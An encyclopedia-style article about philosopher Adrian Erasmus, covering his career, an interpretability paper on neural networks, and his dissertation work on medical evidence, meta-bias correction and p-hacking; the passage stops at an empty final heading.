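# Adrian Erasmus, philosopher of medical evidence and AI interpretability

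## Education, academic posts and collaborators

Adrian Erasmus is a philosopher of science at the University of Alabama who studies how medical researchers draw conclusions from evidence, and how biases distort those conclusions. Readers who follow artificial intelligence are more likely to know Erasmus from "What is Interpretability?", written with Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher. It appeared online in 2020 and in the 2021 volume of the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. The paper concerns neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values. People who build or use these programs often cannot say why they gave a particular answer. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher held that explanations are available, although many writers have concluded otherwise, and that people have confused having an explanation with being able to understand it. The philosopher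 Yunus Prasetya published a reply, which Erasmus and Brunet answered in "Interpretability and Unification" (2022). Later work on machine learning in medicine, such as "The Allure of Simplicity", cites the original paper.

Most of Erasmus's other publications concern medicine. The interpretability paper became the last chapter of a doctoral dissertation about predicting whether treatments will work.

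### Johannesburg and Cambridge

Erasmus completed an MA in philosophy with distinction at the University of Johannesburg in 2014. The university's *Staff Members* page lists the dissertation's title as *A Tracking Theory of Prediction*, so Erasmus was already working on prediction seven years before the doctorate. Erasmus won the university's John Broadbent Essay Prize in Philosophy in 2015 and was a temporary lecturer there in 2017, teaching a first-semester module on the philosophy and history of management.

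Erasmus thanks many Johannesburg philosophers in the acknowledgements of the doctoral dissertation *Predicting the Effectiveness of Medical Interventions* (2021), and singles out two. Erasmus writes that Alex Broadbent, a philosopher of epidemiology, "cultivated my interest in philosophy of medicine", and credits Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem with passing on a passion for philosophy as a discipline. The first chapter also adopts Broadbent's analysis of what it means for a disease to have a single cause.

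Erasmus earned his doctorate in the Department of History and Philosophy of Science at the University of Cambridge, where he was a member of the college Hughes Hall. He submitted his dissertation in May 2021, with Jacob Stegenga as supervisor and Anna Alexandrova as advisor. The Oppenheimer Memorial Trust, the department and the college funded his doctorate.

Stegenga's work is the closest to Erasmus's. According to Stegenga's curriculum vitae, Stegenga moved to Cambridge as a lecturer in 2016, gained a chair there in 2021 and left for NTU Singapore in 2024. It also lists two books from 2018, *Medical Nihilism* and the textbook *Care and Cure*, and a 2020 article with Zoë Hitzig on p-hacking, a way of analysing data that can exaggerate a result. Erasmus wrote a dissertation chapter on p-hacking, and cites Stegenga for the view that medicine tends to overestimate how well treatments work and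 underestimate the harms of drugs.

### Alabama and the research affiliations

According to the University of Alabama, Erasmus joined its philosophy department as an assistant professor in autumn 2021. He is also assistant director of the university's McCollough Institute for Pre-Medical Scholars, which serves undergraduates preparing for medical school, and teaches its Medical Foundations courses. Another philosopher, Ted Poston, directs the institute. The university's spring 2024 faculty profile, *Adrian Erasmus*, and the biography under a May 2025 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog both list him as an assistant professor. PhilPeople's directory page *University of Alabama Department of Philosophy* includes a 2026 article by Erasmus and another forthcoming one among the department's publications. This suggests that he was still affiliated with the department in 2026,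 but the entries don't include his job title.

The 2025 biography adds two research affiliations. One is with Durham University's Centre for Philosophy of Epidemiology, Medicine and Public Health, which its web page describes as a collaboration with the University of Johannesburg. Durham's *Management Team* page lists Broadbent as a director and Erasmus as an associate, so Erasmus is still connected to his Johannesburg teacher. The other affiliation is with the University of Johannesburg. In April 2022 Erasmus listed its Institute for the Future of Knowledge, a cross-disciplinary research centre. By 2025 he listed himself as a senior research associate in its Department of Philosophy.

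In the blog post *Philosophy of Medicine*, Erasmus presents the syllabus of an Alabama course taken mainly by philosophy majors in the department's medical concentration and science students on the pre-medical track. The course grew out of part of an undergraduate module Stegenga taught at Cambridge, and it still relies on *Care and Cure*. Erasmus has since reworked it around the American medical system and added case studies, partly to counter the belief that philosophy has little practical use. For the next version, Erasmus plans to add scenes from medical dramas that physicians consider realistic, such as *The Pitt*.

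Erasmus also teaches philosophy of science and philosophy of AI, and reports trying to give those courses the same practical weight "with slightly less success". Erasmus thinks this is because medical problems strike students more viscerally than the "oftentimes detached and opaque science of AI". This is one teacher's impression, and the post includes no student evaluations or enrolment figures.

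### Co-authors

According to a University of Exeter profile, Tyler Brunet is a former evolutionary biologist who turned to philosophy in graduate school and works mainly on molecular biology and evolution. Brunet moved to Exeter from Cambridge, and by April 2022 was in Exeter's Department of Sociology, Philosophy and Anthropology with support from the Leverhulme Trust. The fellowship there, under the philosopher of biology John Dupré, concerned two views of what living things are made of. Process philosophy takes processes to be basic, while the "new mechanism" describes organised parts and their activities. Brunet has also applied category theory, a branch of mathematics, to models of causation. New mechanism is relevant to Brunet's work with Erasmus because "What is Interpretability?" applies four accounts of explanation to neural networks, one of which comes from new mechanism.

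Eyal Fisher was at the Cancer Research UK Cambridge Institute when he, Erasmus and Brunet wrote the paper. One of the paper's examples is a breast cancer classifier built on ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network. Erasmus and Brunet wrote the 2022 reply to Prasetya without Fisher.

Erasmus's work on statistical bias includes a 2020 publication on data-dredging in medical research, the practice of searching through data for a striking result. Erasmus wrote it with Bennett Holman, a philosopher of science, and John Ioannidis, a physician and epidemiologist known for criticizing unreliable research findings. Part of the third chapter of Erasmus's dissertation draws on this publication.

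### The dissertation

*Predicting the Effectiveness of Medical Interventions* is about why it is hard to predict reliably whether a treatment will work. The question depends on the distinction between efficacy and effectiveness, which Erasmus takes from the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane. Efficacy is a treatment's capacity to produce its intended effect under ideal conditions, usually those of a trial. Effectiveness is its capacity to do so in ordinary use, either generally or in a particular population. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure in a trial of middle-aged, otherwise healthy people. The trial supports a claim of efficacy, but it cannot alone establish that the drug will be effective at a clinic whose patients are mostly over eighty and take several other medicines.

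Erasmus adopts the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright's everyday phrases for the difference between efficacy and effectiveness. "It works somewhere" is a claim of efficacy, while "it works generally" and "it will work for us" are claims of effectiveness, the latter about a specific group of people. Stegenga adds "works for me", the claim that matters to a single patient, which Erasmus treats as the extreme case of a population of one. Erasmus thinks the general effectiveness claim is the easiest to justify and the claim about one patient the hardest, because a doctor has to show both that the treatment works generally and that its general capacity extends to this person. This ranking suits a doctor who reasons from a general claim to a particular patient, but it fits less well when researchers have run a trial among the very people they want to treat, since they may then have good grounds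 for "it will work for us" and hardly any for "it works generally".

The definition also specifies what counts as an intended effect. Stegenga understands a disease as a failure of a bodily mechanism combined with a state that is bad for the person who has it. Erasmus therefore counts a treatment as effective if it prevents or modifies either the failure or the bad state. For example, a painkiller that relieves arthritis pain without changing the joint is effective.

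Researchers usually measure efficacy in a randomized controlled trial (RCT), which assigns participants by chance to receive a treatment or a comparison such as a placebo. Random assignment tends to spread other differences, such as age or severity of illness, evenly between the groups. Participants usually do not know whether they are taking the placebo, and often the researchers who record the outcomes do not know either. The researchers then compare the groups using an outcome measure, a formula that turns the two sets of results into a number called the effect size. Suppose 10 of 100 people on a drug have a stroke, compared with 20 of 100 on the placebo. One outcome measure subtracts the two rates and gives a reduction of 10 percentage points. Another divides them and gives a risk half as large. Both numbers describe efficacy in the people studied, so estimating efficacy in other people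 requires extrapolation.

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several studies into one estimate. This estimate is more precise than one from a small trial, but combining studies does not remove a bias they all share.

Evidence-based medicine, which its early advocates announced in 1992 as a new paradigm for medical practice, ranks these methods in an evidence hierarchy according to how well they support conclusions about treatments. Meta-analyses and RCTs are at the top, along with systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a question by a set procedure. Below them are observational studies, in which researchers do not assign the treatment. Mechanistic evidence, which concerns the parts and processes by which a treatment produces its effect, usually ranks near the bottom with expert opinion.

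Critics object to the hierarchy for different reasons, and Erasmus places much of the dissertation within this dispute. Donald Berwick, an early supporter of evidence-based medicine, came to think that its preference for statistics had led medicine to neglect laboratory work and small studies. Some philosophers argue that predicting effectiveness accurately requires mechanistic evidence. Others doubt that RCTs or meta-analyses deserve their high rank, or reject any hierarchy. Stegenga has done both, questioning whether meta-analysis is the "platinum standard" of evidence in a 2011 article and rejecting hierarchies in a 2014 article, "Down with the Hierarchies".

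The dissertation has five chapters, each on a different obstacle to prediction:

1. Chapter 1 compares the classification of diseases by cause, by symptoms and by underlying mechanism, and argues that the choice should depend on the goal, with mechanisms the most relevant when the goal is to predict effectiveness.
2. Chapter 2 adapts the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, a scheme for setting out how evidence supports a claim, to combine statistical with mechanistic evidence.
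3. Chapter 3 sets out the costs of p-hacking and argues that in some contexts researchers may nevertheless have good reason to do it.
4. Chapter 4 proposes a "bias dynamics model" for correcting estimates of effectiveness for meta-biases, which are distortions such as publication or sponsorship bias that do not come directly from a trial's own methods.
5. Chapter 5 argues that neural networks are explainable, and defines interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is more understandable to its user.

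Neural networks are related to the topics of the other chapters because hospitals had begun to use them for the predictions those chapters discuss. In 2021, Erasmus gave the examples of systems that recommended breast cancer treatments and systems that made predictions in screening, and he warned that biases from training could affect treatment recommendations.

At least four of the chapters have counterparts in journals. *A goal-directed approach to disease classification* (Erasmus 2026) returns to the theme of Chapter 1. PhilPeople lists a 2024 article in *Erkenntnis* with the same title as the p-hacking chapter, and the bias dynamics model is due to appear in *Philosophy of Science*. Unlike these, the Chapter 5 paper, written with Brunet and Fisher, came before the chapter.

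In the introduction to his dissertation, Erasmus writes, "I do not defend an overall thesis". Dissertations in this field commonly argue for one main claim, so he anticipates the complaint that his covers too much in too little depth. He answers that separate chapters allow a closer look at concrete problems that philosophers and medical researchers care about. As a result, the dissertation offers no general account of how much each obstacle matters relative to the others. Most of the arguments are independent, so a critic who rejects the defence of p-hacking can still accept the account of interpretation. Chapters 1 and 2 are more closely connected, because both rely on knowledge of mechanisms to improve predictions about treatment.

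## Predicting whether a treatment will work

A successful trial can mislead a health ministry in two ways. The ministry's patients may differ from the people in the trial, or the published result may exaggerate what the treatment did even for those people. In Chapter 2 of the dissertation, Erasmus proposes a way to check for such differences between patients, and Chapter 4 contains a formula for correcting exaggerated results.

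### Whether trials are enough

Supporters of evidence-based medicine generally hold that good RCTs or meta-analyses are enough to justify the claim that a treatment works. Erasmus calls them evidential monists. They distrust reasoning from mechanisms because it has gone badly wrong. Doctors knew that disturbed heart rhythms killed some patients in the year after a heart attack, and inferred that drugs that suppressed those rhythms would save lives. A trial called CAST showed that the drugs raised mortality.

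Opponents want mechanistic evidence as well. In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that scientists need both statistical and mechanistic evidence to establish a causal claim. Erasmus calls this view evidential dualism, and uses "evidential pluralism" for the looser view that one kind is sometimes enough. Confusingly, *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), which Williamson co-wrote, uses "Evidential Pluralism" for the view that both kinds are needed.

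Mechanistic evidence is also hard to define. Erasmus reserves the term for information about the specific parts, activities and organisation of the pathway from treatment to outcome. A looser definition, such as "evidence of a mechanism", would include ordinary trial results, because a solid correlation between a drug and recovery is already some evidence that a mechanism connects them. The level of detail must also suit the purpose. The frequency of a gene variant in a population suits the planning of a national programme, but a doctor treating one patient needs that patient's genotype. An RCT can also supply mechanistic evidence if researchers design it to test how a mutation alters the response to a drug.

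The two camps also disagree about how often patients differ from trial participants in ways that matter, and Erasmus thinks this disagreement has had too little attention. Monists consider such differences rare. They apply a trial result to new patients unless they have a compelling reason not to. Gordon Guyatt and colleagues, leading figures in the movement, wrote in 2015 that doctors "will usually not find a compelling reason". The monists' opponents reply that trials exclude so many people that the participants are seldom typical.

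Erasmus checked some of the evidence for the monists' assumption. Post and colleagues had cited a systematic review by the organisation Cochrane as showing that patients do about as well outside RCTs as inside them, but the review compared randomized with non-randomized trials, and their results sometimes differed. A drug's relative effect does tend to stay stable from one RCT to the next, but the philosopher of medicine Jonathan Fuller has pointed out that this only compares trial populations with one another. A later Cochrane review supports the monists better, since it found little difference between the results of RCTs and those of well-conducted observational studies, which usually have looser entry criteria.

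The opponents' case also has a gap. Patients almost always differ from trial participants in some way, but the differences may not change the treatment's effect, and Erasmus does not estimate how often they do. His argument for looking at mechanisms is therefore strongest where a mistake would do serious harm and evidence about the mechanisms already exists.

### Causal consistency

Erasmus uses the term "causal consistency" for what two populations must share if a treatment is to work the same way in both. It is a matter of degree and has three parts:

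- **Causal structure.** The pathway from the treatment to the outcome is the same in both populations.
- **Causal enablers.** Factors outside the pathway that the treatment needed in the trial are also present among the new patients.
- **Causal inhibitors.** Factors that would obstruct the treatment, and were absent from the trial, are also absent among the new patients.

Codeine illustrates a difference in structure. It relieves pain only after the body has converted it to morphine, and people with two inactive copies of the gene for the converting enzyme get little relief. Erasmus illustrates an inhibitor with the penicillin family of antibiotics, which stop bacteria from building their cell walls. The resistant strain MRSA has acquired a gene for a protein that these drugs bind only weakly, so it can keep building its walls. Food would be an enabler for a hypothetical pill that the gut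 absorbs only with a meal. The pill might do well in a trial that provided meals and fail where patients often go hungry.

### Toulmin's scheme and the efavirenz case

Erasmus uses Toulmin's model of argument to combine the relevant differences with trial results, and tests it on a real decision. In 2015 the government of Zimbabwe adopted efavirenz, a cheap antiretroviral drug for HIV, based on RCTs. Patients soon reported neuropsychological side effects, and many stopped treatment.

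Researchers in a team led by the Zimbabwean geneticist Collen Masimirembwa had been publishing relevant evidence since about 2008. They had found that a variant of the gene CYP2B6 slows the body's breakdown of efavirenz and could lead to such side effects. About 20% of Zimbabweans carry it, according to a then-forthcoming paper by Park and colleagues from which Erasmus takes the case. The researchers warned against the decision, without success. In Toulmin's terms, the argument for adopting the drug looks like this:

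| Part | Its role | The efavirenz argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | Efavirenz will work as well for Zimbabweans with HIV as it did in trials |
| Data | The evidence for the claim | RCTs measured its efficacy, mostly in North Americans |
| Warrant | The link from data to claim | The two populations are causally consistent |
| Backing | Support for the warrant | No mechanistic evidence |
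| Rebuttal | Grounds for an exception | About 20% of Zimbabweans carry a variant that slows metabolism of the drug, with side effects that lead patients to stop |
| Qualifier | The strength of the claim that remains | Effectiveness will probably be substantially lower than in the trials |

The layout shows an assumption that the trial results alone would not. Nobody had supplied backing for the warrant, and evidence for a rebuttal had already been published. Erasmus suggests that an evidential monist could also use the scheme to show that a particular case contains no compelling reason for doubt.

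The case also shows how much the scheme leaves open. Efavirenz still acts on the virus in people who metabolize it slowly. Erasmus predicts lower effectiveness because patients with side effects stop taking the drug, so the size of the drop depends on how many stop. For illustration, if half of the carriers stopped and everyone else continued, 10% of patients would lose the benefit, and if every carrier stopped, 20% would. The dissertation contains no such estimate. It also doesn't specify whether the 20% figure counts people with one copy of the variant or only those with two, a distinction that matters for codeine. Erasmus lists the same variant under both causal structure and causal inhibitors, so someone counting rebuttals would count it twice.

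A critic might say that Bayesian networks do the whole job better. These are diagrams of variables joined by arrows, with a probability for each variable given the ones that point to it. With enough data, a researcher could use one to calculate the chance of successful treatment in a population with more slow metabolisers. Park and colleagues proposed a related method for efavirenz, using rules that Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed for transferring causal conclusions from one population to another.

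In reply, Erasmus distinguishes two ways of amalgamating evidence. Mathematical amalgamation turns several sets of evidence into a number, as a meta-analysis does. Systematic amalgamation is collecting, organising and evaluating evidence to find out what is relevant, as reviewers do before a meta-analysis. He offers Toulmin's scheme for the systematic work, and researchers may still build a network afterwards. He adds that researchers often lack the probabilities a network needs, and that officials and the public find the mathematics hard to follow.

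This is a good answer to the objection that the scheme is redundant, but it gives little reason to prefer Toulmin's diagram to a network for organising, because researchers can draw a network's arrows before they have any numbers. For efavirenz, the arrows would run from gene to metabolism, from metabolism to side effects and from side effects to stopping treatment, which is clearer than two overlapping boxes of rebuttals.

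The wider dispute has since turned to whether using mechanistic evidence allows bias, and Jones and colleagues collect the objections. Jeremy Howick, a defender of evidence-based medicine, argues that people usually understand mechanisms incompletely, and that giving mechanistic evidence more weight benefits drug companies. Sung and Holman point to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that US regulators approved early, largely on mechanistic evidence, and that its maker later abandoned. Andreoletti and Teira argue that a rule such as "approve after two positive RCTs" is harder to game than a standard that requires judgement.

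Jones and colleagues answer that the label "mechanistic" does not indicate a study's quality, since mechanistic studies range from RCTs to animal experiments and reviewers can assess each for bias. Reviewers can also check studies with different weaknesses against one another. Jones and colleagues respond to the worry about discretion by describing how the International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies possible carcinogens. Separate groups of experts judge the human, animal and mechanistic evidence, and a table fixed in advance then determines the classification. Erasmus's scheme has a place for each consideration but no comparable rule for how far a rebuttal should weaken a claim, so Andreoletti and Teira's objection applies more strongly to it than to the agency's procedure.

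### Meta-bias and the correction formula

Even if the patients match the trial participants in every relevant respect, a prediction will fail if the trial results are inflated. In *The Bias Dynamics Model*, Erasmus (2023) argues that guidelines on bias overlook one source of inflation, meta-biases, which come from the values and norms of a research community. The guidelines focus on methodological biases, which come from the way researchers conduct, analyse or report a trial. One example is confounding, where the treatment and comparison groups differ in some other factor that affects the outcome. Reviewers can look for methodological biases in a single study, but the effects of meta-biases become visible only when someone compares sets of studies.

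Publication bias is the simplest example. Murad and colleagues found in 2018 that studies with positive results were 3.90 times more likely to be published than those with negative results. A reader could not detect this bias from any single published trial. Sponsorship bias is the tendency of trials to favour whoever paid for them. A 2017 Cochrane review found that industry-sponsored trials were 1.27 times more likely than others to report beneficial outcomes.

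Sponsorship bias is harder to separate from methodological bias, because a sponsor's influence often works through ordinary faults such as selective reporting. Erasmus answers that the faults behind favourable results may differ from trial to trial, and that the overall pattern can be clear even when nobody can identify the fault in any one trial. Sponsored trials might also have favourable results for an innocent reason, which is that companies drop weak drugs before the trial stage and so test better ones. Erasmus responds by citing trials that compare two drugs directly, where the results tend to favour the sponsor's own drug.

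The bias dynamics model corrects for meta-biases with a multiplier. It works on the absolute risk reduction (ARR), the difference between the rates of a bad outcome in the two groups. ARR_S is the reduction in the study and ARR_T the reduction to expect in the target population. Erasmus gives the formula as:

ARR_T = δARR_S, where 0 ≤ δ ≤ 1

The bias coefficient δ ideally represents the combined effect of all meta-biases. A value of 1 leaves the trial result unchanged, and a value of 0 reduces the benefit to zero. Erasmus took the idea from physics, where a coefficient of friction corrects a calculation about a moving object, and he credits an appendix in Stegenga's *Medical Nihilism* as an inspiration. Unlike friction coefficients, bias coefficients should be updated with new evidence about research practices. Each would apply to one research area and one outcome, so statins might have one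 coefficient for heart attacks and another for strokes. An organisation such as Cochrane could publish them.

His worked example uses a meta-analysis in which statins reduced heart attacks by 0.81 percentage points over six years. Erasmus multiplies this by an assumed coefficient of 0.45, which gives 0.3645, or about 0.36 points, although the article prints 0.37. Among 10,000 people, the expected benefit falls from 81 fewer heart attacks to about 36.

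The 0.45 is an assumption. To justify a low value, Erasmus cites a study of trials comparing one statin with another, in which the odds of a significant result favouring a given drug were sixteen times greater with industry funding. He acknowledges that this doesn't give the exact effect of meta-biases. A more basic problem is that the study measured how often results were favourable, whereas the coefficient has to represent how much they were inflated.

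### Where the coefficients would come from

Researchers can't randomly assign publication bias to some trials and not others, so in his dissertation Erasmus considers comparing the published trials of a treatment with all the completed ones. This would measure inflation directly, but other biases in the same trials would distort the comparison. He finds simulations more promising, in which researchers choose a drug's true effect and then add the bias.

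Tabatabaei Ghomi and Stegenga, in *Simulation of Trial Data to Test Speculative Hypotheses about Research Methods*, did this for antidepressants. They generated 315,000 trials, using a 50-point scale of depression and figures from a large meta-analysis of real trials. Some simulated drugs beat the placebo by five points, and one did a point worse. They treated every trial with a positive result as published, and gave the others a set probability of publication, from 1 (no bias) down to 0.1. The lowest value is plausible. According to data from US regulators, about half of real antidepressant trials had positive outcomes, while 94% of the published ones reported positive results, and they calculate that this corresponds to a probability of about 0.06.

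At 0.1, publication bias could add one or two points to a drug's apparent advantage over placebo, enough to make a useless drug look effective. Tabatabaei Ghomi and Stegenga also found that the inflation was greater for weak drugs than for strong ones, and in small trials than in large ones. This variation is a serious problem for a model with one coefficient per research area and outcome.

Suppose, for example, that a weak antidepressant has a true advantage of 1 point and an apparent advantage of 2, while a strong one has a true advantage of 5 and an apparent advantage of 5.1. The correct coefficients are 0.5 and about 0.98. If researchers applied a compromise of 0.75 to both, they would overestimate the weak drug's advantage at 1.5 points and underestimate the strong drug's at about 3.8. The difference between the drugs would then appear to be about 2.3 points instead of 4.

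Erasmus reports the finding about weak and strong drugs in the dissertation, but keeps the single multiplier. A better correction would probably vary with the size of the observed effect and the size of the trials. Tabatabaei Ghomi and Stegenga say that their method can estimate the real effect from an observed effect and a known level of bias.

Another limitation is that δ must lie between 0 and 1, so the published formula suits only benefits that are real but overstated. If bias makes a drug that is worse than placebo look beneficial, the true effect has the opposite sign from the published one, and multiplying by δ cannot reverse it. Reported harms need to be corrected upward. The 2017 Cochrane review found that sponsored trials were also more likely to show less evidence of harm, so a doctor who multiplied a reported rate of side effects by 0.45 would make the error worse.

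An average for a field also doesn't show how biased the evidence for a particular treatment is. Erasmus accepts that researchers in a sponsored trial with a positive result have not necessarily done anything wrong. But a large, publicly funded trial with every outcome reported would get the same discount as a set of small trials with many missing results. Narrower categories would help, but they would leave fewer studies for estimating each coefficient.

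Estimating each bias separately also risks double counting. Publication bias is one way sponsors get favourable results, so separate estimates for publication and sponsorship bias would partly measure the same thing. If each were 0.8 (again an invented figure), multiplying them would give 0.64, which is too severe to the extent that the biases overlap. A single coefficient estimated for all meta-biases together avoids this, and Erasmus recommends simulation partly because it can control for overlap.

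He says less about overlap with methodological bias. Erasmus proposes that reviewers rate individual studies for bias before applying the coefficient. In the dissertation he says that correcting for meta-biases has the advantage of indirectly correcting for some methodological biases. But if the reviewers have already excluded or discounted a sponsored trial for selective reporting, the coefficient may penalise it again for the same fault. To prevent this, researchers would have to estimate coefficients from studies that had already passed the same assessment.

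### Fuller's alternative

Fuller (2018), in *Meta-Research Evidence for Evaluating Therapies*, had already argued that doctors should use meta-research, the study of research practices, when they judge treatments. He calls the findings of meta-research meta-evidence, or evidence about how strongly other evidence supports a hypothesis. In one of his cases, a physician reads a company's trial and becomes confident that a drug works. She then becomes less confident when she learns that industry-sponsored studies are 1.32 times as likely as other studies to report favourable efficacy results.

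An objector might say that sponsorship statistics are irrelevant to whether this drug caused these recoveries. Fuller replies that they bear on whether the physician really has the unbiased evidence she thought she had. He expresses this with a standard rule of probability, in which H is the hypothesis that the drug works and E is unbiased positive evidence for it:

p(H) = p(H|E)p(E) + p(H|¬E)p(¬E)

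Suppose, with invented numbers, that the physician would be 90% confident that the drug works (H) if she had unbiased evidence (E), and 30% confident if she didn't. If she is 90% sure that the trial was unbiased, she should be 84% confident that the drug works. If the statistics reduce that 90% to 60%, her confidence in the drug falls to 66%, even though unbiased evidence would still support H just as strongly.

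Erasmus presents his model as the next step after this proposal, but Fuller's method lowers a physician's confidence that the drug works, while the bias dynamics model lowers the benefit the physician expects. Most of the findings that both philosophers cite are about how often studies report or publish favourable results. These fit Fuller's method better because they bear directly on whether to trust a result, not on how many points to subtract from it. Fuller's method is less useful to a doctor who must weigh a statin's benefit against its side effects, since it gives no corrected figure to replace the 0.81 points.

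## P-hacking and when it may be justified

The bias dynamics model corrects for distortions across many trials, whereas p-hacking can distort the results from a single data set, often without the researcher noticing. Erasmus argues that p-hacking is sometimes warranted in Chapter 3 of his dissertation and in the 2024 article *p-Hacking*.

### What counts as p-hacking

Researchers commonly test a treatment against a null hypothesis, which states that the treatment makes no difference. They calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one they observed if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. A single test of a useless drug will therefore produce a significant result, called a false positive, about one time in twenty.

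Researchers can test the same hypothesis in many ways. Erasmus imagines a trial of a new migraine drug. The researcher could compare all the participants, only the women, or only people aged 31 to 40. She could also measure how long the pain took to fade, and choose among several statistical tests. Methodologists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom, and nobody can analyse data without making some. Erasmus defines p-hacking as exploiting them, intentionally or not, in a way that may exaggerate support for one prespecified hypothesis.

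By including the words "or not", Erasmus counts two kinds of conduct as p-hacking. One researcher might try every combination and report the best. Another might see a nearly significant result among women, look next at women aged 31 to 40 because that seems sensible, and find significance there. She has run only two tests, but she would have run a different second test if the first had come out differently. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) write that the usual definition covers strategies "targeted at" making non-significant results significant, which describes the first researcher better than the second.

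A p-hacker starts with a hypothesis and keeps it, which distinguishes p-hacking from HARKing and data fishing. HARKing is "hypothesizing after the results are known", a term that Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, traces to a 1998 article by Kerr. In data fishing, researchers search many variables for any correlation. Erasmus places all three under data-dredging bias, the distortion that comes from probing data in unplanned ways.

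Erasmus's definition of p-hacking does not require concealment. A researcher can p-hack even if she lists every analysis she ran, although her readers can then adjust their confidence. This conflicts with *Data-dredging bias* (Erasmus, Holman and Ioannidis, 2021), which describes p-hacking as one of several practices that all involve reporting results without accurately describing how the researchers got them. The difference matters later because openly reported p-hacking is much easier to defend than hidden p-hacking.

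Erasmus also changed how he describes p-hacking. The abstract of his Cambridge talk *P-hacking* (Erasmus, 2021) has "a misuse of analytic techniques", while the abstract of the 2024 article has "the use of analytic techniques". The later wording suits his thesis better, since it is nearly contradictory to call a misuse warranted.

### The progestogen trials

Erasmus's main real example concerns progestogens, hormones that doctors have given to prevent miscarriage. In 2017 researchers gathered 29 meta-analyses of these drugs, 19 of which had concluded that the drugs worked. They then looked at 22 trials that reported a preregistered primary outcome, which means the investigators had publicly named their main measure in advance and could not swap it for a more favourable one. Only one of the 22 found a statistically significant benefit. When the researchers combined the results, the risk was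 the same with a progestogen as with a placebo (a ratio of 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.07).

Erasmus thinks p-hacking in the other trials is the likely explanation. He argues that if publication bias were responsible instead, the ratio of 21 non-significant trials to one significant trial would imply more than 1,000 unpublished studies. This is a good reason to doubt that publication bias was the only cause, but it does not exclude a mixture of publication bias, p-hacking and weaker trial methods. The 2017 researchers had also raised selective publication as a possibility.

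Later evidence complicates the example, because it suggests that searching subgroups can find the patients a drug helps as well as produce false hope. *Progestogens for preventing miscarriage*, a 2021 Cochrane review, found that the drugs probably make little or no difference overall, but that one form, vaginal micronized progesterone, may help women who have early bleeding and have miscarried before. PRISM, an earlier trial with 4,153 participants, had similar results. According to *Progesterone in recurrent pregnancy loss*, a 2026 review, live births in PRISM rose by only 3 percentage points overall but by 15 points among women with three or more earlier miscarriages.

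### How many positive results are false

A significance threshold of 0.05 does not mean that only 5% of positive results are false. The proportion also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses were true to begin with. Erasmus takes a formula for this from Ioannidis's work:

FPRP = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + (1 − β)π]

The false-positive report probability (FPRP) is the share of positive results that are false. The false-positive rate, α, is the chance that a false hypothesis gets a significant result, and π is the proportion of hypotheses that are true. The study's power, 1 − β, is the chance that it detects a true effect. In Erasmus's example, 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true and the power is 0.8. Honest testing yields 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 36% of the positive results are false.

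To show the effect of p-hacking, Erasmus draws on *False-positive psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn 2011), which simulated researchers exploiting their freedom on data with no real effect. He adapts the simulated choices to an imaginary study of a heart drug. The researcher measures both blood pressure and cholesterol, collects more data when the cholesterol result is close to significance, takes account of the patients' sex, and drops one of three groups. In the simulation, four such choices together raised α from 0.05 to 0.607. Putting that value into the formula raises the FPRP to 87%.

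Erasmus holds the power at 0.8 in this calculation, although repeated analysis also makes it easier to detect effects that are real. Correcting this changes little, even if the p-hacker never misses a true effect:

| 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest testing | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| P-hacking, power still 0.8 | 80 | 546 | 87% |
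| P-hacking, power of 1 | 100 | 546 | 85% |

The choice of 0.607 matters far more. Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021), a critical blog post, points out that no single practice in the simulations raised the false-positive rate above 12.6%, and that reaching 60.7% requires all four at once. At 12.6%, the FPRP would be about 59%, which is still much worse than 36%. The 87% figure applies to someone who uses all four practices rather than just one.

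Mark Rubin of Durham University denies that p-hacking must raise α. In one of his examples, a researcher gets a p-value of 0.061, removes an outlier, gets 0.032 and reports only the second result. On the "error statistical" view of the philosopher Deborah Mayo, both tests count, and the chance of at least one false positive is about 0.098 if the tests are independent. In *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, Rubin (2026) defends a "formal inference" view, on which only the reported test counts and its error rate remains 0.05. He compares p-hacking to testing 20 athletes for drugs and announcing the one positive result, and argues that testing the other 19 does not make that athlete's test less accurate.

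This is right about the athletes, but the 20 athletes correspond to 20 different hypotheses. P-hacking in Erasmus's sense is more like testing one athlete 20 times and reporting only the positive result. If the athlete is clean and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one positive is 64%, and anyone deciding on a ban would want to know about the other 19 tests. Rubin would reply that each reanalysis tests a slightly different statistical hypothesis. But a doctor wants to know whether the drug works, and Rubin accepts that hiding null results can bias broader conclusions like this one if those results are relevant and count as evidence against an effect. He also sets aside false discovery rates and similar measures, so his argument does not directly challenge the 87% figure.

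Even a p-hacked result carries some information. Hitzig, an economist, and Stegenga use Bayes' theorem to show why, where H is the hypothesis and E the evidence:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

Evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly when it was likely if the hypothesis is true, P(E|H), and less strongly when it was likely anyway, P(E). In *The Problem of New Evidence*, Hitzig and Stegenga (2020) argue that p-hacking raises both probabilities, so it may strengthen or weaken the support. They imagine a drug that does nothing for trial participants as a whole, for men or women, or for the young or the old, but appears to prevent heart attacks in young men. After so many attempts, some group was likely to show a benefit, just as somebody is very likely to be struck by lightning twice even though any particular person is very unlikely to be.

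P-hacking usually makes a positive result less convincing, as Erasmus's figures illustrate. An honest positive result raises the probability that the hypothesis is true from 10% to 64%, while a p-hacked one raises it to about 15%, even with perfect power. P-hacking makes a positive result more convincing only if it increases power by a larger factor than it increases α. Here α rises twelvefold, while power can rise by a quarter at most. Hitzig and Stegenga's exception is therefore most plausible where power is low without p-hacking and the extra analyses are few and well chosen.

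### Weighing the consequences

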